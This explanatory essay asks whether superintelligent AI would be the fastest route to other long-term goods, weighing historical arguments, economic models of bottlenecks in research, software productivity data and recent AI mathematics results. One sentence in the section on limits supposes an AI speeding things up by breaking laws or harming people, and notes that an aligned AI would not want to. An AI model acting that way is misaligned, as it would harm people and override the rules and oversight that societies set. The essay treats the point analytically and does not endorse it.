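# Would superintelligent AI be the fastest route to every other long-term good?

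## The claim that superintelligence is the fastest route to other goods

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, which most writers picture as a machine, that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Many writers on the long-term future and some leaders of AI companies expect that a superintelligence with the right aims would bring about most other valuable things, including cures for disease, an end to poverty, answers to open questions in physics, and settlements beyond Earth. Some also conclude that anyone who cares about those things should work on AI instead of working on them one at a time.

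In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from creative work in science to social skills and general wisdom. It could run on a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not single intellects, and they do many things worse than one person would, such as holding a real-time conversation. The exclusion matters because, to be the fastest way to a cure, superintelligence would have to get there sooner than the scientific community, firms, governments and charities.

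An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its makers, or humanity at large, intend. Whose intentions should count is a separate question. A long-term good is anything valuable whose benefits could last for generations, such as health, safety or knowledge.

Intelligence interests these writers because it is instrumentally general, meaning that it helps achieve a very large number of different ends. Reading is an everyday example. Learning to read makes it easier to fix a boiler, claim a tax refund, and do thousands of jobs the learner has never thought of. But it doesn't follow that someone who urgently needs a boiler fixed should start by learning to read.

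The boiler is a reason to separate the claim about superintelligence into three. The weak claim is that once aligned superintelligence exists, progress on a given good would be faster. The strong claim is that effort put into superintelligence brings the good sooner than the same effort put into people and institutions working on the good directly, with ordinary or specialised tools. The evaluative claim is that sooner is better.

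Simple arithmetic separates the weak and strong claims. Suppose direct work would achieve some good in *D* years, while aligned superintelligence is *A* years away and would then need another *S* years to achieve it. The weak claim requires only that *S* be less than *D*. The route through superintelligence is faster only if *A* + *S* is less than *D*, which a small *S* does not guarantee. This comparison is still a first approximation, because the strong claim concerns what extra effort achieves. If superintelligence will arrive on the same date whatever a particular donor does, spending her money on it will not make the good arrive sooner, however small *A* + *S* is. None of this settles the evaluative claim, because the faster route could carry a risk that nobody ought to take.

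### The last invention

The statistician I. J. Good held the weak claim decades before Bostrom gave his definition. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought one could probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. People would then educate the machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. From that point he expected "explosive" development in science, far faster than ever before, with medicine among the fields making "giant strides every month". He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

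Good expected the machines to bring overpopulation once disease had gone, and unemployment caused by efficient robots. He thought they would need to compensate by giving useful political and economic advice. In a note after the essay, an editor of the volume suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them, and that human scientists might get clues from experiences that no one can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, has not held up well, but the suspicion that intelligence helps more with some problems than with others has held up better than Good's predicted date.

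The best-known version followed three years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since those activities include designing machines, it could design better machines than people can, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is roughly what later versions mean by "aligned", but a Gizmodo article that quotes the passage leaves it out. Good's sentence is about what people would no longer need to invent once they had the machine, and includes no comparison with what they could invent in the meantime.

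### What would follow, and how fast

Bostrom's 1998 paper is mainly about when superintelligence might arrive and why people would build it. He predicted demand for better drugs, relief from dull or dangerous jobs, entertainment and military advantage. Someone could accept all of these predictions while wishing that the demand did not exist. He also gave a reason to expect wide effects. If one AI excelled in a field, others could copy the relevant program and match it immediately, without repeating the training.

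In 2003 Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, drew the conclusion for every other field. A superintelligence would be much better at research than any human, so all other technology would speed up once it arrived, and it would probably develop quickly any technology that people can now foresee. His list ran as follows:

- very powerful computers
- weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely
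- space travel, including self-reproducing interstellar probes
- the elimination of ageing and disease
- fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation
- uploading, which means scanning a brain and running its structure on a computer
- the revival of people whose bodies had been frozen after death
- fully realistic virtual reality

Not everything Bostrom listed is a good, since whether weapons that can disarm a rival or control over people's motives would be welcome depends a great deal on who holds them. Later in the paper, he named disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering as problems that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate. He found it hard to think of any problem that it could not solve or "at least help us solve". The words "at least help" weaken the case considerably, because a thing can help with a problem without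 being the fastest way to solve it. The paper also deliberately offers little support for its claims. Bostrom called it a "cartoonish sketch", and he mostly inferred from the definition of superintelligence that an intellect better than people at science will do science better.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given figures for the weak claim, though for what he calls "powerful AI", which falls short of superintelligence. His *The Adolescence of Technology* defines it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In a passage that the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) reproduces, he predicts that such AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of human progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. This speed-up of roughly ten times is a forecast, not a measurement, and Amodei's company sells AI. The 5 to 10 years also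 begin only once powerful AI exists. If that were twenty years away, a treatment that ordinary research would deliver in fifteen years would arrive sooner without it.

Amodei makes this prediction for one area of science and doesn't extend the same rate to everything. He finds it implausible that better-than-human intelligence would "add very little", since he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems that a large group of very capable people would speed up drastically. He also rejects the opposite extreme, and writes that the truth is probably a "messy admixture" that varies by task and field. He approaches the question through the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task goes when more intelligence is applied and all else stays fixed.

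### Building the tool before doing the task

The strong claim needs a reason to think that a lack of intelligence is what holds the other goods back. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short answer to a magazine-style question about what will change everything, argues that human brain power is "arguably" the chief factor limiting the rate at which civilisation develops, because every invention and theory has had to pass through a human mind. If so, raising intelligence should speed up progress on all the other goods at once. But Bostrom mostly recommends raising it by means other than machines, including education, infant nutrition, less pollution, drugs that improve memory, and better scientific institutions. A charity fighting poverty might also fund infant nutrition, so the premise about brain power doesn't yet give a reason to prefer AI to pursuing the other goods directly.

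Demis Hassabis turned the strong claim into a business plan. He co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, in 2010. McDowell (2026), reporting on a public conversation at Stanford, writes that Hassabis pitched the company to investors as a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. By "everything else" he meant the big questions of science, such as the nature of time and of reality. He explained that there were too many for one lifetime, so he chose to build tools that would help the best experts work faster. He now also includes productivity and much else in the second step.

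His reasoning is strongest for a person who wants answers to many problems. The work of building a general tool helps with all of them, but someone who cares about a single problem gets only a small part of that benefit. So superintelligence could be the fastest route to a whole set of goods even if there are faster routes to several of them individually.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's most famous scientific result, is an awkward fit for the plan to build general intelligence first. Researchers trained it on some 150,000 protein structures that structural biologists had determined over fifty years of laboratory work, and it then predicted the three-dimensional shapes of about 200 million proteins. It grew out of methods that DeepMind had developed on games, which supports working on general methods. But it is a specialised tool that people working directly on a problem can use, and biologists got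 it without waiting for a general intelligence.

Hassabis said in June 2026 that three million researchers around the world were using AlphaFold. He described artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, as still to come, and said people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity", the period before machine intelligence transforms everything.

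Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind, reached a version of the strong claim by comparing risks. In *Jaan Tallinn*, an episode of the Manifold podcast from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he explained why he worked on AI safety rather than biological risk. If humanity removed every biological risk, it would still face the risk from AI, whereas removing the risk from AI would give it very powerful AI, which could probably deal with biological risk too. This argument gives AI safety priority only if no biological catastrophe comes first.

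Tallinn was comparing one kind of safety work with another, not recommending that AI be built faster. He recalled being fascinated by discussions he sat in on at DeepMind, while feeling that each new invention took years off the time left. "Effort put into superintelligence" can therefore mean research that makes systems more capable, which may bring superintelligence sooner, or research on alignment, which may improve the odds that superintelligence is worth having without changing when it arrives.

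### Whether sooner is better

Good's 1965 paper opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." This is a much stronger claim than the one about the last invention, because it makes early arrival a condition of survival. Bostrom's 2003 paper ends with a similar judgement, that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". His reason was the order in which dangerous technologies arrive, not simply impatience for cures. Six years later, Bostrom called it an open question whether the consequences would be for better or worse, and noted that the downside includes existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

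The company heads are more guarded about dates than about benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes the risks as "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future, which leaves open how fast AI should be developed. Hassabis worries about a "race to the bottom" among AI laboratories and wants regulation that can keep pace.

It is easier to find people describing the argument for hurrying despite the risks than defending it. Issawiki's *AI will solve everything argument against AI safety* summarises it as the view that the world's other problems are so pressing that people should get to general AI as fast as possible and gamble on its turning out well. The page also expresses doubt that this makes much sense. Tallinn, asked for the strongest case against worrying about AI, gave a similar argument. He said that, on some assumptions, an expected-value calculation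 (which weights each outcome by its probability) could favour risking everyone's death. He didn't believe the argument, but he would not put its chance of being right at zero.

Whether hurrying to build superintelligence is worth the risk depends largely on the alternative. Let *V* be the value of a good outcome and *p* the chance that hurrying kills everyone. If the alternative is a world worth *W* that never builds superintelligence, hurrying is better whenever (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *W*, so a large enough *V* makes almost any *p* short of certainty look acceptable. If the alternative is to build it later, with a lower chance of disaster *q*, hurrying is better only if the value lost by delaying is greater than (*p* − *q*)*V*. A larger *V* then strengthens the case for waiting, unless the loss from delay grows with it.

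### The argument for dropping other causes

The practical conclusion appears most plainly on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, a post that drew replies in May 2025, starts from the premise that superintelligence is coming. It argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept that superintelligence would be extraordinarily good at work on global health and development, pandemics and animal welfare, and even at deciding which causes matter most. It therefore questions spending money now on problems that AI will probably solve, assuming the AI is aligned with human values.

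The author anticipates several answers. People may not appreciate what superintelligence could do, may expect it only in the distant future, or may be attached to a particular cause. They may also think that present suffering matters in its own right, or that even superintelligence will be unable to solve some problems. The author considers none of these as pressing as the danger that advanced AI leads to catastrophe, global totalitarianism or extinction. The author recommends moving time and money into AI safety, especially into using AI to solve the alignment problem, and does not call for building superintelligence sooner.

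When pressed by a commenter, the author conceded that the post was unclear because it assumed alignment in one place and doubted it in another. The argument can still cover both possibilities. An aligned superintelligence will finish the work on poverty or disease anyway, and a badly misaligned one may undo whatever that work achieved. In either case, today's direct work seems to have little lasting effect, while alignment research seems to have a large one. This version of the argument doesn't depend on the evaluative claim, but it does require superintelligence to arrive fairly soon and be decisive.

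The claim also leaves out what happens before superintelligence arrives. One commenter observed that even if AI were certain to eradicate all disease in five years, many children would die of malaria in the meantime, and donations could save some of them. The author agreed that donating would be worthwhile in that case, but replied that nobody has that certainty. Another commenter asked whether an aligned AI would serve the values of the public or those of the technology companies paying for the research. A third disputed the strong claim directly. He expected that an extra dollar or hour spent on anything to do with general AI would make no difference to it, while the same dollar could do good in global health. The author suggested moving into AI policy as one option, but called the objection fair and admitted to having no good answer about what the average effective altruist could do to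 help.

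## How the argument works and what limits the speed-up

Whatever the good, the case for reaching it through superintelligence rests on four premises:

- What mainly holds back progress on the good is a set of problems that thinking can solve.
- Superintelligence thinks far better than people do.
- The superintelligence is aligned, and someone applies it to this good.
- It arrives soon enough.

Only the strong claim needs the premise that superintelligence will arrive soon enough, meaning before the people already working on the good would achieve it without it. Superintelligence thinks better than people by definition. An aligned AI may still not be used to pursue the good, because its owners may want it to sell advertising instead. Most of the disagreement is about timing and whether better thinking is what the good needs.

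### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The premise about thinking sounds more obvious than it is, partly because people use "intelligence" in two ways. It can mean cognitive abilities such as reasoning, memory and planning, or it can mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition that many writers on AI take from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding's reply to an essay by Lukas Gloor, argues that most talk about superintelligence confuses the two.

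If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in general, the argument is valid but uninformative. A superintelligence would be far better than people at curing a disease simply because it is defined as far better at achieving any goal. One could likewise define a "superdoctor" as a doctor who cures every patient, and infer that hiring her would cure everyone in a hospital. The definition gives no reason to expect such a machine. The usual evidence is that AI systems keep getting better at games, code or mathematics, but this is evidence of growing cognitive ability, while the conclusion is about achieving goals in general. Vinding likens this shift in meaning to a "motte and bailey" argument, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged.

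Vinding argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and power stations would supply no more energy. People could then start improving the machines, but many engines and power stations already run at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double a couple of times at most. He also points out that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has stayed fairly stable or slightly declined. He accepts that cognitive ability is "a highly significant factor" in growth, but objects that other writers treat it as nearly the only one.

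A draft book chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), disputes the same premise on different grounds, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities, each suited to its own life, and extra ability can be a burden if it uses more energy. Anyone who expects superintelligence to solve a problem should therefore be able to name the abilities the problem requires, which, according to the chapter, enthusiasts seldom do. Problems such as poverty and climate change look intractable partly because solving them requires huge numbers of self-interested parties to change their behaviour, and a solution has to be morally acceptable to those parties as well as effective.

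The chapter also argues that a maximally intelligent machine would need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late. This objection is weaker, because the argument for superintelligence doesn't require maximal intelligence.

The best reply to the charge of ambiguity is to give up the broad meaning. A defender can say that "intelligence" means cognitive ability and then offer evidence, one good at a time, that more of it would speed things up. Amodei does this for biology, which looks like an unpromising field because its experiments are so slow. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, accounts for more than half of all progress there. He then looks at what held those discoveries back:

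- A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill and not a lengthy random search.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.
- Successful projects were often scrappy afterthoughts without much funding.
- Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of clever researchers could work on them at the same time.

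Amodei concludes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Some of his evidence has other explanations. The same people may succeed repeatedly because success brought them better laboratories, and a discovery can look overdue in hindsight even though other tools it needed were still missing. But his questions are about cognitive ability, and the answers could have been the opposite, so the reply avoids the trick that Vinding describes.

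The reply also weakens the example of the IQ of 200. Cars would be no faster on the first morning, but existing technology is largely the result of earlier thinking, and what matters is how different technology would be ten or thirty years later. Limits on engine efficiency matter for goods that consume a lot of energy, but they barely affect a mathematical proof. The drawback of the reply is that it makes the premise about thinking an ordinary empirical claim, which could be true of one good and false of another, so no one can establish it for all goods at once from the definition of superintelligence.

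### Comparing the routes

Even when a good is held up mainly by a lack of thinking, the strong claim can fail because of timing. The earlier comparison was between the *D* years that direct work would take and the *A* years until superintelligence arrives plus the *S* years it would then need, but it gave no value for *S*. Suppose that a share *f* of the direct route's time goes to steps that no amount of intelligence can shorten, such as waiting to see whether patients relapse. If we also assume, very generously, that superintelligence finishes everything else instantly, then *S* is *fD*.

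If everyone stops working on a good and waits for superintelligence, the good arrives after *A* + *fD* years. This is faster than direct work only when *A* is less than (1 − *f*)*D*. Suppose a good would need 40 years of direct work. If a fifth of that time cannot be shortened, waiting is faster as long as superintelligence is less than 32 years away. If nine-tenths cannot be shortened, superintelligence has to arrive within 4 years. These limits generously assume that superintelligence would do the remaining work instantly, but the assumption makes little difference here. If it did that work ten times faster instead, the limits would fall to about 29 years and 3.6 years.

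But hardly anyone proposes stopping all other work. Suppose direct work continues, with slow and fast steps evenly mixed, and superintelligence arrives after 20 years. Half of the work is then complete, and only the slow part of the other half still takes time. If *f* is 0.2, the good arrives after 24 years, compared with 28 if work had stopped until superintelligence arrived. If *f* is 0.9, it arrives after 38 years, compared with 56.

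As long as direct work on a good continues, the later arrival of an aligned superintelligence can only shorten the total time needed, and it will if any of the remaining work can go faster. The weak claim is therefore easy to defend, because it holds for almost any unfinished good, even one that superintelligence would bring forward by only a few months.

With direct work continuing, the total is *A* + *f*(*D* − *A*) years, so the strong claim depends partly on *f*. Bringing superintelligence forward by one year saves 1 − *f* years, while taking one year off the direct job saves *f* years. When *f* is 0.2, a year off the arrival of superintelligence is worth four times as much as a year off the job. When *f* is 0.9, it is worth a ninth as much. The claim also depends on what each of those years costs, which can differ greatly. A patients' charity could perhaps shorten a project by a year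 by paying for a second laboratory, but it would struggle to bring superintelligence forward by even a day. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this difficulty about the extra dollar.

Expecting superintelligence also affects which direct work is worth doing now. A scientist who expects it in 20 years should start the long trials, collect the samples and build the telescope, and leave the puzzles for later. If she could do all the slow steps first, the 40-year project would finish after 20 years when *f* is 0.2, and after 36 when *f* is 0.9. Often she can't, because a trial can't begin until there is a drug to test.

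### What intelligence cannot hurry

*f* depends on which steps are slow. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a powerful AI, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and lists five factors that would still limit them.

The speed of the outside world limits how much intelligence can accelerate research. A more intelligent experimenter can't make cells and animals grow faster, and many experiments have to happen in sequence because each builds on the one before. A large project may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce. Amodei extends this point to hardware, materials, existing software and anything that involves communicating with people.

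A lack of data may also limit the speed-up. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

Some systems are inherently complex or chaotic, so tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. The standard example is three bodies moving under gravity. Even an extremely powerful AI could generally predict such a system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

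People also limit the speed-up, through laws on clinical trials, habits they don't want to change, and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power and supersonic flight, both of which work well technically.

Finally, physical laws set limits that even a superintelligence could not exceed. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information during computation requires a minimum amount of energy.

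Amodei expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" by these limits at first, but he expects most of them to loosen over time as AI finds ways around them, though physical laws will not change. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or design an instrument that collects the missing data. It might also help improve the system of clinical trials, or improve the underlying science until trials become cheaper or less necessary.

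If he is right, *f* is large for a project that must finish in five years and smaller for one that has fifty. This supports the weak claim considerably but the strong claim less, because getting around an obstacle also involves slow steps. For example, a new particle accelerator takes years to build no matter who designs it. Amodei says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order, which his framework doesn't answer.

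Unlike the other limits, some of those that come from people could be bypassed by an AI willing to break the law or harm people. Amodei notes that an aligned AI would not want to do this. The argument needs the AI to be aligned for the good to be worth having, but alignment also makes the AI slower. How much slower depends on whose intentions it follows, since a patient and a regulator may disagree about which delays are worth keeping.

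### A ceiling on the speed-up

Amodei's list has no numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) took up Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence and built a quantitative model. It treats research as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment or analysing the results. The model has three main ingredients: the share of tasks that AI and other machines perform (γ, gamma), how productive the machines are at those tasks for what they cost, and how far poor performance at one task holds back research as a whole (θ, theta).

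If *r* is the output at each task, the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of *r*^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ).

The formula averages the outputs of the tasks, and θ determines which kind of average it takes. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary mean, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the outputs' reciprocals. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the bottlenecks become strict and the whole process moves at the pace of its slowest task. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1 and one of them improves without limit, the ordinary mean also grows without limit. The harmonic mean stays below 2, and with strict bottlenecks the result stays at 1.

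This lets us calculate the most that AI could speed up a laboratory with a fixed budget. At the start, people perform every task, each task gets the same amount of money, and the rate of progress is 1. AI then takes over a share γ of the tasks and does them without limit at almost no cost. The laboratory moves the money it saves to the tasks that people still perform, so the funding and output of each of these tasks rise by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

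The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. The AI's tasks add nothing to that average, because the reciprocal of an unlimited output is zero. Human tasks make up a share 1 − γ of the total, and each has a reciprocal of 1 − γ, so the average is (1 − γ)² and the rate of progress is 1/(1 − γ)². If AI does half the tasks, the ceiling is 4 times the original rate, and if it does nine-tenths, the ceiling is 100 times. With strict bottlenecks, only the money moved to human tasks helps, so the ceiling is 1/(1 − γ), or 2 times and 10 times the original rate in the same two cases.

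Jones reaches the same results by a more general method. In his solution, unlimited productivity at the machines' tasks multiplies the rate of progress by (1 − *s*)^(−1/*b*), where *s* is the share of research spending that goes to machines and *b* is θ/(θ − 1). At θ = −1, *b* is one half and the exponent is −2. If the machines start out as cost-effective as people, *s* equals γ, and the formula gives 4 and 100. As θ falls towards minus infinity, *b* approaches 1 and the results approach 2 and 10. If the machines are already cheaper than people, *s* is smaller than γ and the ceiling is lower, because the laboratory has already received part of the gain.

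His formula for the rate of progress also covers AI that is merely very good. For a field in which people did everything at the start, it gives these multiples:

| Share of tasks AI performs | θ = −1, AI 100 times as cost-effective as people | θ = −1, AI productivity without limit | Strict bottlenecks, AI productivity without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 28 | 100 | 10 |
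| 99% | 84 | 10,000 | 100 |

When AI performs half the tasks, an AI that is 100 times as cost-effective as people already delivers most of the possible gain, so making it more capable adds little. The AI's ability becomes the limit again when it performs nearly all the tasks.

Jones's examples start from current research, where labour accounts for about two-thirds of spending, according to official figures. With θ = −1, unlimited productivity at all the tasks that machines already perform would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, because the rest need microscopes, buildings or electricity, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Much larger gains require AI to take over human tasks. If it took over a quarter of them, with unlimited productivity at all machine tasks, old and new, progress could be up to 4 times as fast. If it took over 90 per cent, progress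 could be up to 225 times as fast.

For progress to become ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however well it did them. If it took over 80 per cent of them rather than 60, the machines' productivity would need to improve only about tenfold rather than about a hundredfold. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does each one. This limits what a narrow AI could achieve but is fairly encouraging for superintelligence, which is broad by definition. The tasks superintelligence can't do will mostly be non-cognitive.

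All of this depends on θ. Jones relies on a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found a negative value in every field and a value of about −1 in the median one. But their estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, and may not hold for a machine that is a million times better than any team member. Jones also offers a cruder check. Inverting one large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet progress in understanding economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is Vinding's point about computing power and economic growth, and the model shows how to answer it. Computers became extremely productive at a small share of the tasks, and a superintelligence would be able to do many more.

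The ceilings could be too low. The model holds γ fixed, but Amodei expects AI to invent ways to avoid the slow tasks, which would raise γ. The ceilings could also be too high, because the model assumes that extra money always buys extra speed, and doubling the budget of a ten-year trial doesn't produce an answer in five years. Where money can't shorten the wait, superintelligence could speed things up by a factor of at most 1/*f*, which is 5 when *f* is 0.2 and only 1.1 when it is 0.9. Jones adds that his multiples describe the initial burst. The gain shrinks later in fields where ideas get harder to find.

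Broad goods, such as a higher standard of living, face a further obstacle that Jones calls the "double bottleneck". They depend on progress in many fields, and slow fields limit overall progress much as slow tasks limit progress within a single field. Even so, a modest speed-up makes a large difference if it lasts. He calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, people in 150 years would have about 50 times today's standard of living, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

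### Evidence from software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI already does much of the work and websites record each stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption were probably using AI privately.

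The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete a whole assignment alone. Together they raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by about 180 per cent. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50 per cent, and the number of releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by 30 per cent.

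The gap between 180 and 30 per cent overstates the loss a little, because agents that work alone can make commits but can't publish releases. Without them, commits rose by roughly 140 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The gap also appears within a single generation of tools. Autocomplete more than tripled the lines of code that developers changed, but raised commits by 36 per cent and releases by only 10 per cent. Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when it is ready.

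Their estimate of how poorly AI output substitutes for this human effort corresponds to θ = −3 in Jones's terms, a tighter bottleneck than in his median field. At that value, his ceilings would be about 2.5 times when AI does half the tasks and 22 times when it does nine-tenths. Their own model is stricter because it holds the human effort at each later stage fixed, whereas Jones's laboratory can move money to wherever the delay is. With their fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by no more than about 59 per cent. That figure is illustrative, since they fitted the values to the autocomplete results alone and describe the model as highly stylised.

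They also checked whether anyone used the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps got no more total use in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings by then rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find good ones, but the data don't show which.

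Demirer and colleagues circulated the study as a working paper, without peer review. It leaves out software that companies write for their own use and has no direct measure of quality. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so as they were getting busier. To test for this, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23 per cent, far less than the 109 per cent for agents that work alongside developers.

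Randomised experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20 per cent slower in the first half of 2025. It began a larger experiment that August, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) therefore considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up.

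The coding study is good evidence that a huge gain at one stage can produce only a small gain at the end. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which could presumably both write and review code. The tools are already moving in that direction. Agents that work alone raised the number of pull requests, which are proposals to merge finished changes into a project, by 72 per cent, more than twice their effect on commits. The authors expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow if AI takes over more of the later stages. Software is also an easy case for AI because almost none of the work requires waiting for biological growth.

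### Specialised AI as a rival route

The comparison of routes has so far treated *D* as fixed, as though people working directly on a good would use today's tools until they finished. Their tools will improve, and many of the new ones will be AI. In the earlier example of a 40-year project, a fifth of the work is impossible to shorten. If specialised AI doubled the speed of the rest, direct work would take 24 years. Stopping to wait for superintelligence would then be faster only if it were less than 16 years away, instead of 32.

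The engineer Eric Drexler built a general account of AI's future around tools of this kind. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides from January 2019, Drexler (2019) argued that AI systems come from research and development and perform tasks, or provide services. Research and development itself consists of tasks, so developers can automate it step by step. Automated research then improves the technology that does the research, and the process leads to services that cover everything people want done. In his account, a general ability to develop new services fills the role that other writers assign to a single general intelligence.

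In his longer report, *Reframing superintelligence*, Drexler expected the automation of human tasks to be incremental but potentially thorough. He thought this process could produce agents, systems that pursue goals of their own accord, but denied that they are a "natural or necessary engine of progress", in a passage quoted on the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* page. In a summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah (2019) gives translation and medical diagnosis as examples of bounded services, and says that on this view AI could surpass human abilities before any single general system emerges.

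If Drexler is right, AI could deliver a good without superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because a marketplace of separate services, like the scientific community, is not a single intellect. Someone who wanted that good would have no reason to wait for a general machine or accept whatever extra risk it brings. The forecast that AI will transform medicine could therefore be correct even if the strong claim about superintelligence is false.

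AI development has so far only partly fit this picture. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex are services for one kind of work, as Drexler expected, but they run on general-purpose language models. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of Claude Code rose sharply when a better general model came out. Money spent on general AI can therefore also improve specialised tools, so a funder can't always support one without supporting the other.

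The specialised route works best when someone can name the missing task and collect the data to train a system on it, as with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It also lets the slow steps towards a good continue while the tools improve. It is weaker when a good depends on hundreds of linked tasks, because each task needs its own tool and people still have to connect them. A general intelligence would have a clearer advantage when nobody yet knows what the missing task is, because nobody could build a specialised tool for it.

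## Mathematics and physics

The argument for superintelligence is most likely to hold in mathematics. A proof requires little besides thought and access to earlier results. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments or regulatory approval, so *f*, the share of the work that intelligence cannot shorten, should be close to zero. If someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can also quickly check every step against the axioms.

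### The record since 2025

AI has improved fastest on problems with known answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that the institute Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected version. Open problems are harder for AI. On Epoch's set of 68 unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, AI solved 2 within a fixed budget and reportedly 5 across all attempts.

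Larger open problems followed in the autumn of 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that such a flow could break down. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, then took another 17 to translate it into Lean and check it. The result covers fluids driven by an outside force, not the unforced case most people have in mind, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, called the problem apparently settled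 but said its evaluation would take time, according to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026).

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of mathematical results from an unreleased AI model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. That is roughly one group of results for every eleven problems. The average result took computing equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The failures would help show which kinds of problem more thinking of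 this sort doesn't solve.

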